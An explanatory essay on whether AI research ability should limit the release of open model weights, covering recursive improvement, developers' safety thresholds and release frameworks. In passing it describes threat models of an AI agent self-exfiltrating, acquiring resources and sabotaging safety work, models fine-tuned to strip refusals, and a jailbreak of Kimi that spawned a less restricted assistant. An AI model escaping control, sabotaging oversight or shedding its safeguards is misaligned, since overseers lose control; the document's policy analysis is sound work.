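# AI research ability as a threshold for releasing model weights

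## The claim and the background it needs

A company that trains an AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. Most arguments against publishing concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A less familiar argument concerns AI research, which is the work of making better AI models through ideas, code, experiments, data and training runs. On this argument, once a model can greatly speed up that work, publishing it gives everyone who downloads it the means to build stronger models. Research ability should therefore set a limit on open release, perhaps a stricter one than those for weapons.

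### What a download allows

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in current systems, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of sharing a model from fully closed to fully open. Towards the closed end, customers use the model through an app or send it requests from their own software, and some companies also let customers adapt it, but the weights never leave the company's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most such releases leave out the training code and data, so the downloader gets the finished model without what was used to make it, and the common label "open source" is usually wrong.

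Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names four Chinese models among the most capable: GLM 5.3 (Z.ai), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba). OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish open-weight models. Recent estimates put the best open models between a few months and a year behind the best closed ones.

Users run a downloaded model on hardware they own or rent, where the developer can't see how they use it. The amount of hardware they need varies widely. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but Moonshot AI recommends a linked system of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it for anyone without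 such equipment.

Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Bengio and colleagues mention legal drafting, medical notes and minority languages among the uses. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but altering an existing one takes little money or expertise, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Models with their refusals removed are known in the trade as "abliterated", and a search for that word on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

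Nobody can undo a release of model weights. Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved a copy can upload it again or pass it on. Flaws are also hard to fix after release. A company can correct a model it hosts for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

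### Capability thresholds, hosted and downloadable

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must act. A misuse threshold concerns a model's ability to help with a specific harm. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that if a model reached the level of an expert virologist, publishing its weights would be irresponsible. An AI-research threshold has the same form but concerns the ability to speed up or automate AI research. Several developers have written one into their safety policies.

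How a company can act on the threshold depends on where the weights are. A company that hosts its model can let it pass the threshold and add safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring and bans, and can tighten or loosen these a week later. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so partly because the model ran under its oversight.

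Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to judge what the model might become as well as what it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "capability overhang" for improvements that arrive after release and that the safety tests did not reveal. OpenAI dealt with this in August 2025 by adversarially fine-tuning its own gpt-oss models before publishing them. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that even the altered versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. A threshold for open release therefore needs a wider margin than one for a hosted service. Research ability probably needs a wider margin than most abilities, since better software for running a model as an agent can raise it without changing the weights.

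Staging a release gives the developer a little time to reconsider. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and published the weights eleven days later. Until then, it could still have decided to withhold them. Developers alone decide whether to publish weights, as Transformer points out, and they have no shared standard to guide them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for limiting open release by research ability breaks into five premises.

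1. A model can substantially speed up AI research. The quantity at issue is research uplift: how much more research work a person or team gets done with AI help than without it.
2. Whoever downloads the model gets that speed-up. This requires the weights to be useful without the rest of a leading laboratory, above all its research compute, the computing power available for experiments, training runs and running AI research agents.
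3. They could not soon have got it otherwise. A rival open model or a paid subscription may already offer the same help, in which case the marginal risk, the risk that this release adds, is small.
4. More actors with the speed-up means more strong models built without adequate safeguards. The actors need not be malicious; careless or hurried ones would do.
5. The resulting harm comes earlier than, or exceeds, the harm that misuse thresholds guard against.

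If any of premises 1 to 4 is false, the AI-research threshold has little to prevent. If those four are true but premise 5 is false, research ability would still be a reason to withhold a model, but a misuse threshold would usually have stopped the same model already, so the AI-research threshold would seldom change the decision.

### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this claim. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. It describes a level, Threshold Two, at which AI agents could bring themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using little compute and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient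 to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

Past that point, they argue, proliferation becomes more dangerous, because a system can keep getting more capable after it leaks. An AI agent might copy itself out of the company, acquire resources and improve for months or years before it became extremely dangerous. Or attackers might steal the software and use it to build stronger systems, without first having to recruit talented human researchers.

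Neither of these is open release, and the paper's remedy is security against theft and escape. But the argument extends easily to open release. If the weights should be protected from a single well-resourced thief, publishing them to everyone needs a very good justification.

Two details weaken the extension. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with the theft of "critical AI software", which could include training code that an open-weight release normally omits. They also define "little compute" as anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time. A model could meet that condition and still be useless for this purpose to anyone outside the richest laboratories, so crossing Threshold Two would not show that ordinary downloaders gain much.

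The authors call the routes to rapid improvement speculative, propose no metric for Threshold Two and describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They grant that proliferation may strengthen defences, spread the benefits of AI and reduce the concentration of power, but they judge that caution should prevail at Threshold Two until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. They quote Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, which lists the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" among the risks of models that accelerate AI progress. That wording could cover open release but does not mention it.

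In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls an older form of the worry, which led him and others to object to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open. They assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab". He no longer thinks so, because of what people have since learned about compute, training and scaling. He writes that today's downloaders can use a model but not improve it, which amounts to denying premise 2. That is true of most downloaders now, but a model that could do research would bring back part of the old fear, because it would supply the skill they lack, though not the chips.

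danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, rejects the claim while holding that recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is the biggest current problem that people face from AI. Present open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to start such a loop, danielms argues, and laboratories behind the frontier lack the compute to run one with them. The right response is to stop frontier development, which does not require a ban on open weights. (danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and discloses it.) The point about intelligence could expire with some future release. The point about compute is more durable.

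Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, concedes more and still sees little danger. A February 2026 post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, quotes his guess that a minor laboratory might publish a model in 2028 equivalent to one from February 2027. He thinks, though he says he is not confident, that superintelligent systems already at work in the economy and the military by then would probably expose any terrorist group that used the model to build a bioweapon. If this reasoning holds for bioweapons, it should also hold for a latecomer who tries to build a dangerous model, which would undercut premise 5. But it depends on a very large lead being turned into worldwide surveillance very quickly. The post expresses doubt that the lead is large enough, or that any one country could impose such surveillance.

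In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He opposed a ban and asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He left out AI research ability, although Anthropic publishes figures on how much AI speeds up its own research.

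Some people expect openness to have the opposite effect. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, with an exemption for internal and research models. Gold believes this would slow AI development, presumably because a company that gives its product away has less money to develop the next one. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) regards concentration of power as the greatest risk and broad access as a protection against it, which conflicts with premise 4. He would reconsider if he believed an AI model alone could pose a material risk of extinction.

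### Two claims that sound similar

A separate claim is that a developer's own internal loop is dangerous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, discusses an AI system that could design and develop its own successor, and warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, though its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. thezvi's *AI #193* reports that by November the company's share-offering prospectus stated that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

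Threshold One in the paper by Clymer and colleagues is also relevant to this debate. A laboratory reaches it when going without AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The dangers Clymer and colleagues associate with it are sabotage of safety work and unauthorised use of the company's own machines.

All of that can happen while the weights are kept private, and refusing to publish them would not make the loop safer. Evidence from inside Anthropic also does not apply directly to people who might download a comparable model, because they may lack Anthropic's chips, staff and code.

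The other claim is that open weights are dangerous in general, because users can remove the guardrails, nobody can monitor use, and bad actors have access by default. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit such models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says it is misguided to think they are inherently dangerous.

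That dispute is mostly about misuse, and it would continue even if no model could do AI research. The argument about research ability would still apply if safeguards against questions about weapons were perfect. It hardly depends on removing safeguards, because help with writing and debugging training code is ordinary programming help, which developers sell. One promising defence for open weights is also poorly suited to limiting research ability. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful examples out of the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training. Developers can leave out papers on virology, but leaving out machine learning would probably make the model much worse at programming.

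CBS News describes a test by the security firm Mindgard that shows how easily the two subjects are confused. Within a week, Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions and then set up a second assistant with even fewer. A Mindgard researcher said that a jailbroken agent could in theory spawn "a swarm of self-improving jailbroken agents". But the second assistant differed from the first in its instructions. Making a more capable model requires training runs, and the test as described involved none.

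## What speeding up AI research means

People who discuss whether a model can speed up AI research tend to mix up four quantities: how fast someone finishes one task, how much a researcher produces in total, how fast models improve, and how much of the work AI does without a human. These can differ widely even at one company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the staff's estimate very weak evidence. One reason, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, is that a gain for individuals is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

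### Four quantities

Task speed is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. It is often the largest of the four numbers, because people give AI the tasks it is good at. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with a coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent.

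Research uplift is the speedup across all of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher spends one hour of a 40-hour week plotting results, and a model cuts this to five minutes. Plotting is 12 times faster (a task speed of 12), but the week's work still takes just over 39 hours, so the uplift is about 1.02.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's models, proposes a definition of uplift. Imagine that a company could keep its AI tools, or give them up and have every employee work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the value of X that makes the two options equally good. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI usually gives a higher number, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Having X times as many employees is worth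 much less than having everyone work X times faster.

The acceleration factor is the pace at which models improve divided by their pace in a stated earlier period. Redwood Research's best guess is that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster, since progress also depends on computing power. The factor can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research institute, found faster improvement on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI can also take on more of the research without raising the factor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that further automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. A claim about acceleration therefore needs a separate estimate of how much of the acceleration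 is due to AI doing research.

The autonomous share is the part of the work that AI does with no human involvement. In the plotting example it is zero, since the researcher asked for the plots and checked them. Published figures usually use a looser definition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, at 26% in August, and that figure still includes work a person supervised.

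A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR (2026) warns that doubling this horizon does not double the degree of automation. The AI might need help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose that a researcher spends half of each day writing code, and AI makes this ten times faster while the rest of the work stays the same. What used to take a day now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a day, so the total speed-up is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. If the code took no time at all, the total would be 1 / 0.5 = 2, and no improvement in coding can take it any higher. Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

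total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total if that share is 10 times faster | Total if 100 times faster | Total if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
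| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

When AI helps with only half of the work, raising its speed on that half from 10 to 100 times a human's increases the overall speedup only from about 1.8 to 2. When it helps with 99% of the work, the same improvement increases the overall speedup from about 9 to 50. Time spent checking the AI's work reduces these gains. If the researcher in the example needs a tenth of the original day to review the code, the overall speedup falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

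The research work still left to humans may be hard to automate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

The ceiling of 2 is strict only if research needs code and everything else in fixed proportions. Often it doesn't, because when AI writes code quickly, a researcher can build and test several versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to build. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) applies this to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output. If the proportions were fixed and engineers had spent half their time coding, they could at most have doubled their code output, however fast AI wrote it, because the other half of their work would have taken as long as before. Kwa argues that they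 must therefore be substituting some code for other work. The Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics that allows for such substitution, gives an uplift of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8.

That estimate treats every line of code as equally valuable. Kwa, who works at METR, says people there generate a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as code to draw a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. His own estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

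If AI takes over the remaining tasks too, human working time no longer limits output, which then depends on how many copies of the AI a company can run and how fast they work. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Each improvement to the AI would also speed up all of the research instead of only part of it.

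Other limits would then matter more, including chips, training runs that can last three months or more, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether a growing AI workforce can outpace that difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan, Winter and colleagues call r. Progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from past AI progress put r between 1.2 and 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. That is a large assumption, and the data behind the estimates are thin.

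### From assistant to researcher

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take part in any of these at levels of independence that can be roughly ranked.

An assistant helps a person do a task, for instance by explaining an error message or drafting a function. An agent completes a task that a person has specified, such as testing five settings for a training run and reporting which works best. At the highest level of autonomy, a system chooses its own research question, runs the experiments and decides what to do next.

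A system can be on different rungs for different kinds of work. Turing Post gives the example of a model that writes a kernel (a small program that makes chips do a calculation efficiently) with considerable autonomy but needs detailed guidance on the research question. At Anthropic, the lower rungs still account for most of the gain. Responding to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one finding was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

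A system's rung on the ladder also affects who would benefit from its release. An assistant multiplies skill that its user already has, so someone who doesn't know which experiment to run will get little from it. A system at the top of the ladder would supply that skill. Threshold Two in the paper by Clymer and colleagues is close to this case, since it involves a handful of people who have only generic technical skills.

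### Weak and strong recursion

"Recursive self-improvement" is an unhelpful term here because people use it to mean different things. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) found that some apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for fully autonomous growth. They gave up using it as a technical term.

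Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, proposed a simpler division in November 2026, between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, for example, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

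Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the leading AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, following goals their managers set. He wants the law to keep humans in control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

The best reply is that weak recursion may be enough to change the pace. The pace depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next, not on who makes the decisions, which is the basis of Ball's categories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. That requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise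 the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting every route by which it helps, and it could happen while people still choose every project.

By their rough calculation, AI has not reached that point. To reach it, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it seems to be growing. The feedback is also far too weak in older industries such as agriculture. Ball's precedents are therefore good evidence that weak recursion is normal, but they don't show that it will stay weak in AI, because AI is starting to do researchers' work and iron never did ironworkers' work.

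Even an acceleration that later dies out could matter a great deal. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, faulted the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI fully automates it. Ball concedes that weak recursion could make capabilities rise faster over the coming year than they ever have, and could increase the danger in fields such as cryptography and chemical design. He had already predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that the effective workforces of the leading companies would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

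Strong recursion would not guarantee an explosion because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, fully automated research could still slow down if the difficulty of finding ideas rose fast enough. Ball's distinction is more useful for understanding a different danger, that people could lose control over what the next model is like.

### Three hard cases

Premise 1 requires a large research uplift. It does not require strong recursion or a high autonomous share, because a downloader who directs the model and checks its work could still build a stronger model. Speeding up a task greatly is not enough if that task is a small part of the job.

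A model might be able to rewrite training code to run faster but do no other part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. A rewrite that halved training time would equal about nine months of ordinary progress. But this gain would come only once unless the model kept finding more, and it would be smaller if the rewrite covered only part of the program. For example, doubling the speed of a step that takes 20% of the running time makes the whole run only 11% faster. Such a model probably fails premise 1, because people would still have to do nearly all of the research. The faster code could also spread without the model that wrote it.

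A model that finds good ideas but can't run experiments is more useful than Amdahl's law would suggest. Choosing ideas may take up only a twentieth of a researcher's time, but a better choice makes the rest of that time more productive. If the share of experiments that succeed rises from one in ten to one in five, each experiment yields twice as much on average, even though nobody works faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite early evidence for this ability from a study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Such a model could satisfy premise 1 for a team with the staff and chips to test its ideas, but it would do very little for anyone else.

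The last case is a model that makes only post-training cheaper. Post-training follows the first, long training run, and developers use it to turn a raw model into a useful one with examples, feedback and practice tasks. A company building a model from scratch would still have to pay for the first run, but people who download open weights wouldn't, because somebody else has already paid for it. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that repeatedly post-training the same model could be a way to avoid long training runs, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. The case satisfies premise 1 only if cheaper post-training lets people make models substantially more capable, not just better at legal drafting or a minority language. If it does, this is probably the most worrying of these cases for open release, because downloaders would need the fewest resources.

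## AI-research thresholds in developers' safety policies and release proposals

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the severe risks of their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists six that covered AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models. Meta added AI research to its policy in April 2026. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, so they may have to decide whether to release the weights of a model that has crossed their own threshold. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models.

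### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now uses the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes from the company's share-offering documents. The progress must be "attributable to AI", so a company whose models improve faster only because it bought more chips has not met the definition.

Version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress, by which Anthropic meant two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold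 a year, so the higher level meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI research ability under the category "AI self-improvement". Under Version 2, from April 2025, a model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. A model meets that definition if it provides an agent that surpasses human research scientists, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

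Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats research ability as one possible cause of people losing control of AI. In its scenario, AI development speeds up so much that new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the organisation can evaluate them. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, which is a low bar for a leading model in 2026. If it can, Meta runs harder tests, including research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company.

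| Policy | Trigger | Measure of acceleration | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | Automates an entry-level researcher's job; at the higher level, dramatically speeds up AI progress | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Stronger security against theft, at the higher level including theft by states; a written case that the risk from the model's own goals is under control |
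| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High: worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: full automation | Critical: a generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards even during development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Substantially accelerates AI progress; at the higher level, automates any Google AI research team | None in numbers | Security against theft; a safety review before release |
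| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Does a senior research engineer's tasks, or substantially accelerates AI progress | New benchmarks in several fields saturated within six months | Tighter access to the weights; deployment only once safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |

These thresholds require very different rates of progress. Depending on the baseline, a laboratory whose models improved at twice their earlier rate would meet Anthropic's 2025 measure, but they would have to improve much faster to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. Meta's measure does not depend on what causes the acceleration. Under it, progress counts as substantially faster when models saturate at least the two latest benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of publication (a benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones). More chips or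 a run of easy benchmarks could produce that result.

These thresholds are awkward for deciding on open release because most of them refer to the developer's own staff, such as a researcher at Anthropic, every researcher at OpenAI or any team at Google. They measure what the model does for people who already have the chips, code and colleagues. A threshold for publishing weights would have to measure what the model does for outsiders, which could be much less.

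Several of the measures also depend on effects that have already occurred. DeepMind's acceleration level requires that progress has sped up, and OpenAI's Critical measure requires months of evidence. That evidence may become available only after the developer has published the weights.

### Two different worries

Developers give two reasons for having an AI-research threshold, one of which is about other people getting the model. The other, older reason is that capabilities could advance too quickly inside the company. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's 2023 framework, which warned that a burst of capability gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Meta raises the same worry in its scenario of evaluators falling behind.

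Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives the other reason, that powerful models could spread to people who would build or use them unsafely. The American and British government AI institutes raised a version of this concern in a 2024 joint report, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, which said AI agents could "aid the development of AI systems specialized to cause harm". For example, someone could use a research model to build a specialised hacking system. Of the two reasons, this is the one relevant to open release. It is narrower than the five-premise argument because it assumes a builder who wants to do harm.

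### Does guarding the weights rule out publishing them?

Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared include measures to prevent theft of model weights, and METR notes that developers commit to stopping more sophisticated attackers as capabilities grow. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for both security and safeguards against misuse when a model's biological or cyber abilities reach the High level, but its only specific requirement for self-improvement at that level is security. OpenAI could therefore sell a model's research help to customers while being required to keep the weights from leaking.

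If a model is too dangerous to let a thief have, publishing its weights looks indefensible, since the thief could download them. The same applies if a developer mainly fears theft by a rival state, which might use its chips and engineers to do things with a research model that an ordinary downloader could not. The state could also download the weights, so the developer would have to keep them from the public as well, even if nearly everyone else who downloaded them would be harmless.

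Security rules can guard against tampering as well as theft, as Meta's do. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. That is a good reason to guard a model in use inside a company, but it does not show that a published copy would be dangerous. A company may also guard its weights because they are worth a lot of money.

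The strongest reply is that a model may be ahead of every rival when its developer secures its weights but ordinary a year later, when others sell or publish equally capable models. Stealing the weights in the first month could then do serious harm, while publishing them a year later would add little. A developer who argues this way can consistently guard the weights now and publish them later. But the argument requires a threshold that moves with what is already available, and the triggers in the table are mostly fixed, so a model that meets one by doing a senior engineer's research tasks would still meet it a year later.

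A developer whose security rule keeps model weights private can still release them later, but it must explain what has changed by then.

Meta's rules on deployment may be more restrictive than its rules on theft. Under its framework, Meta can release a model rated High only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". If Meta plans to publish the weights, it assumes adversaries can retrain the model, and it trains the model further to estimate its maximum capabilities. Its planned safeguards against loss of control include detecting suspicious behaviour, keeping models easy to monitor and tracking how far autonomous research speeds up AI progress. Most of these require Meta to monitor the model, which it can't do when the model runs on someone else's computer. On a strict reading, a model rated High for research ability could hardly qualify for open release.

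Meta could argue that publishing a model adds little to the risk of loss of control. Its framework treats loss of control as about equally likely in any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, whereas Meta expects cyber and biological harm to come mainly from people who misuse released models. The new version of the framework is also more permissive toward models rated High, replacing the 2025 instruction "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". At the same time, Meta lowered the bar for a High rating. A model now has to contribute substantially to a threat, whereas before it had to make the threat possible in a way nothing else could.

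### A framework written for open weights

Two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and Z.AI, published rules specifically for open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI makes the GLM models. The framework is the closest thing to a published release policy from a leading Chinese open-weight developer.

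It sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full if even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. The developer restricts the release of a yellow model or releases it gradually, for example to vetted researchers first, and suspends or postpones the release of a red model. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in similar stages. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

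The framework recommends stricter thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, mainly because nobody can filter or monitor a downloaded model, and because a release reaches everybody at once, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own. A professional team can also strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without any skill. Similarly, if a well-equipped team used an open model's research ability to build a stronger model and published it, people who could never have built that model would have it too.

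Tse and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they name no threshold for AI research. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private. For their red zone, however, they adopt the red lines of an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which include loss of control. A model could therefore in principle fall in the red zone because of loss of control, even though they do not consider that risk specific to open release. Research ability might count under their framework only in this way.

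The framework lists help with AI research among the benefits of openness, since openness lets researchers with fewer resources build on existing systems. An AI-research threshold would limit that benefit. Anyone who wants both the benefit and a threshold has to specify how much research help is too much, or for whom, and the framework doesn't specify either.

Its method could still accommodate such a threshold. Developers would test what a well-resourced outsider could get the model to do, not just what it does as released, and compare the result with existing tools. Models beyond the closed frontier would get the most intensive checks, and models well below it would get light ones. Most open models would avoid the most intensive checks at present. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable, and they ask developers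 to review the trend periodically.

Nobody can force a developer to follow the framework. Z.AI can apply it to itself, and sites that host models could refuse to carry those rated red. But hosting sites are a weak substitute for a regulator because they do not reliably apply an original model's restrictions to the altered copies that users upload.

### Other proposals

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also proposes tiers, with a model's openness depending on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value could go to approved researchers, as sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank does. Other users could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. The report acknowledges that some models may eventually be too capable for any safe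 tier. It mostly discusses dangers from pathogens, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and does not make research ability a criterion.

Giving access to approved researchers makes good sense for biology, where a virologist at a known institution is probably a safe user. It works less well for AI research, because professional credentials would select the people most able to speed up AI research with the model, who are experts with a laboratory behind them. A scheme for AI research models would have to vet people for what they plan to build and what safeguards they have.

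Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long. The institutes' backing could lend a tier system authority, but governments would have to make it binding. According to the report, without common rules one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after little testing.

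An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, focuses on AI research ability. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes that analysts specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move people and chips to safety research or to applying the AI it already has.

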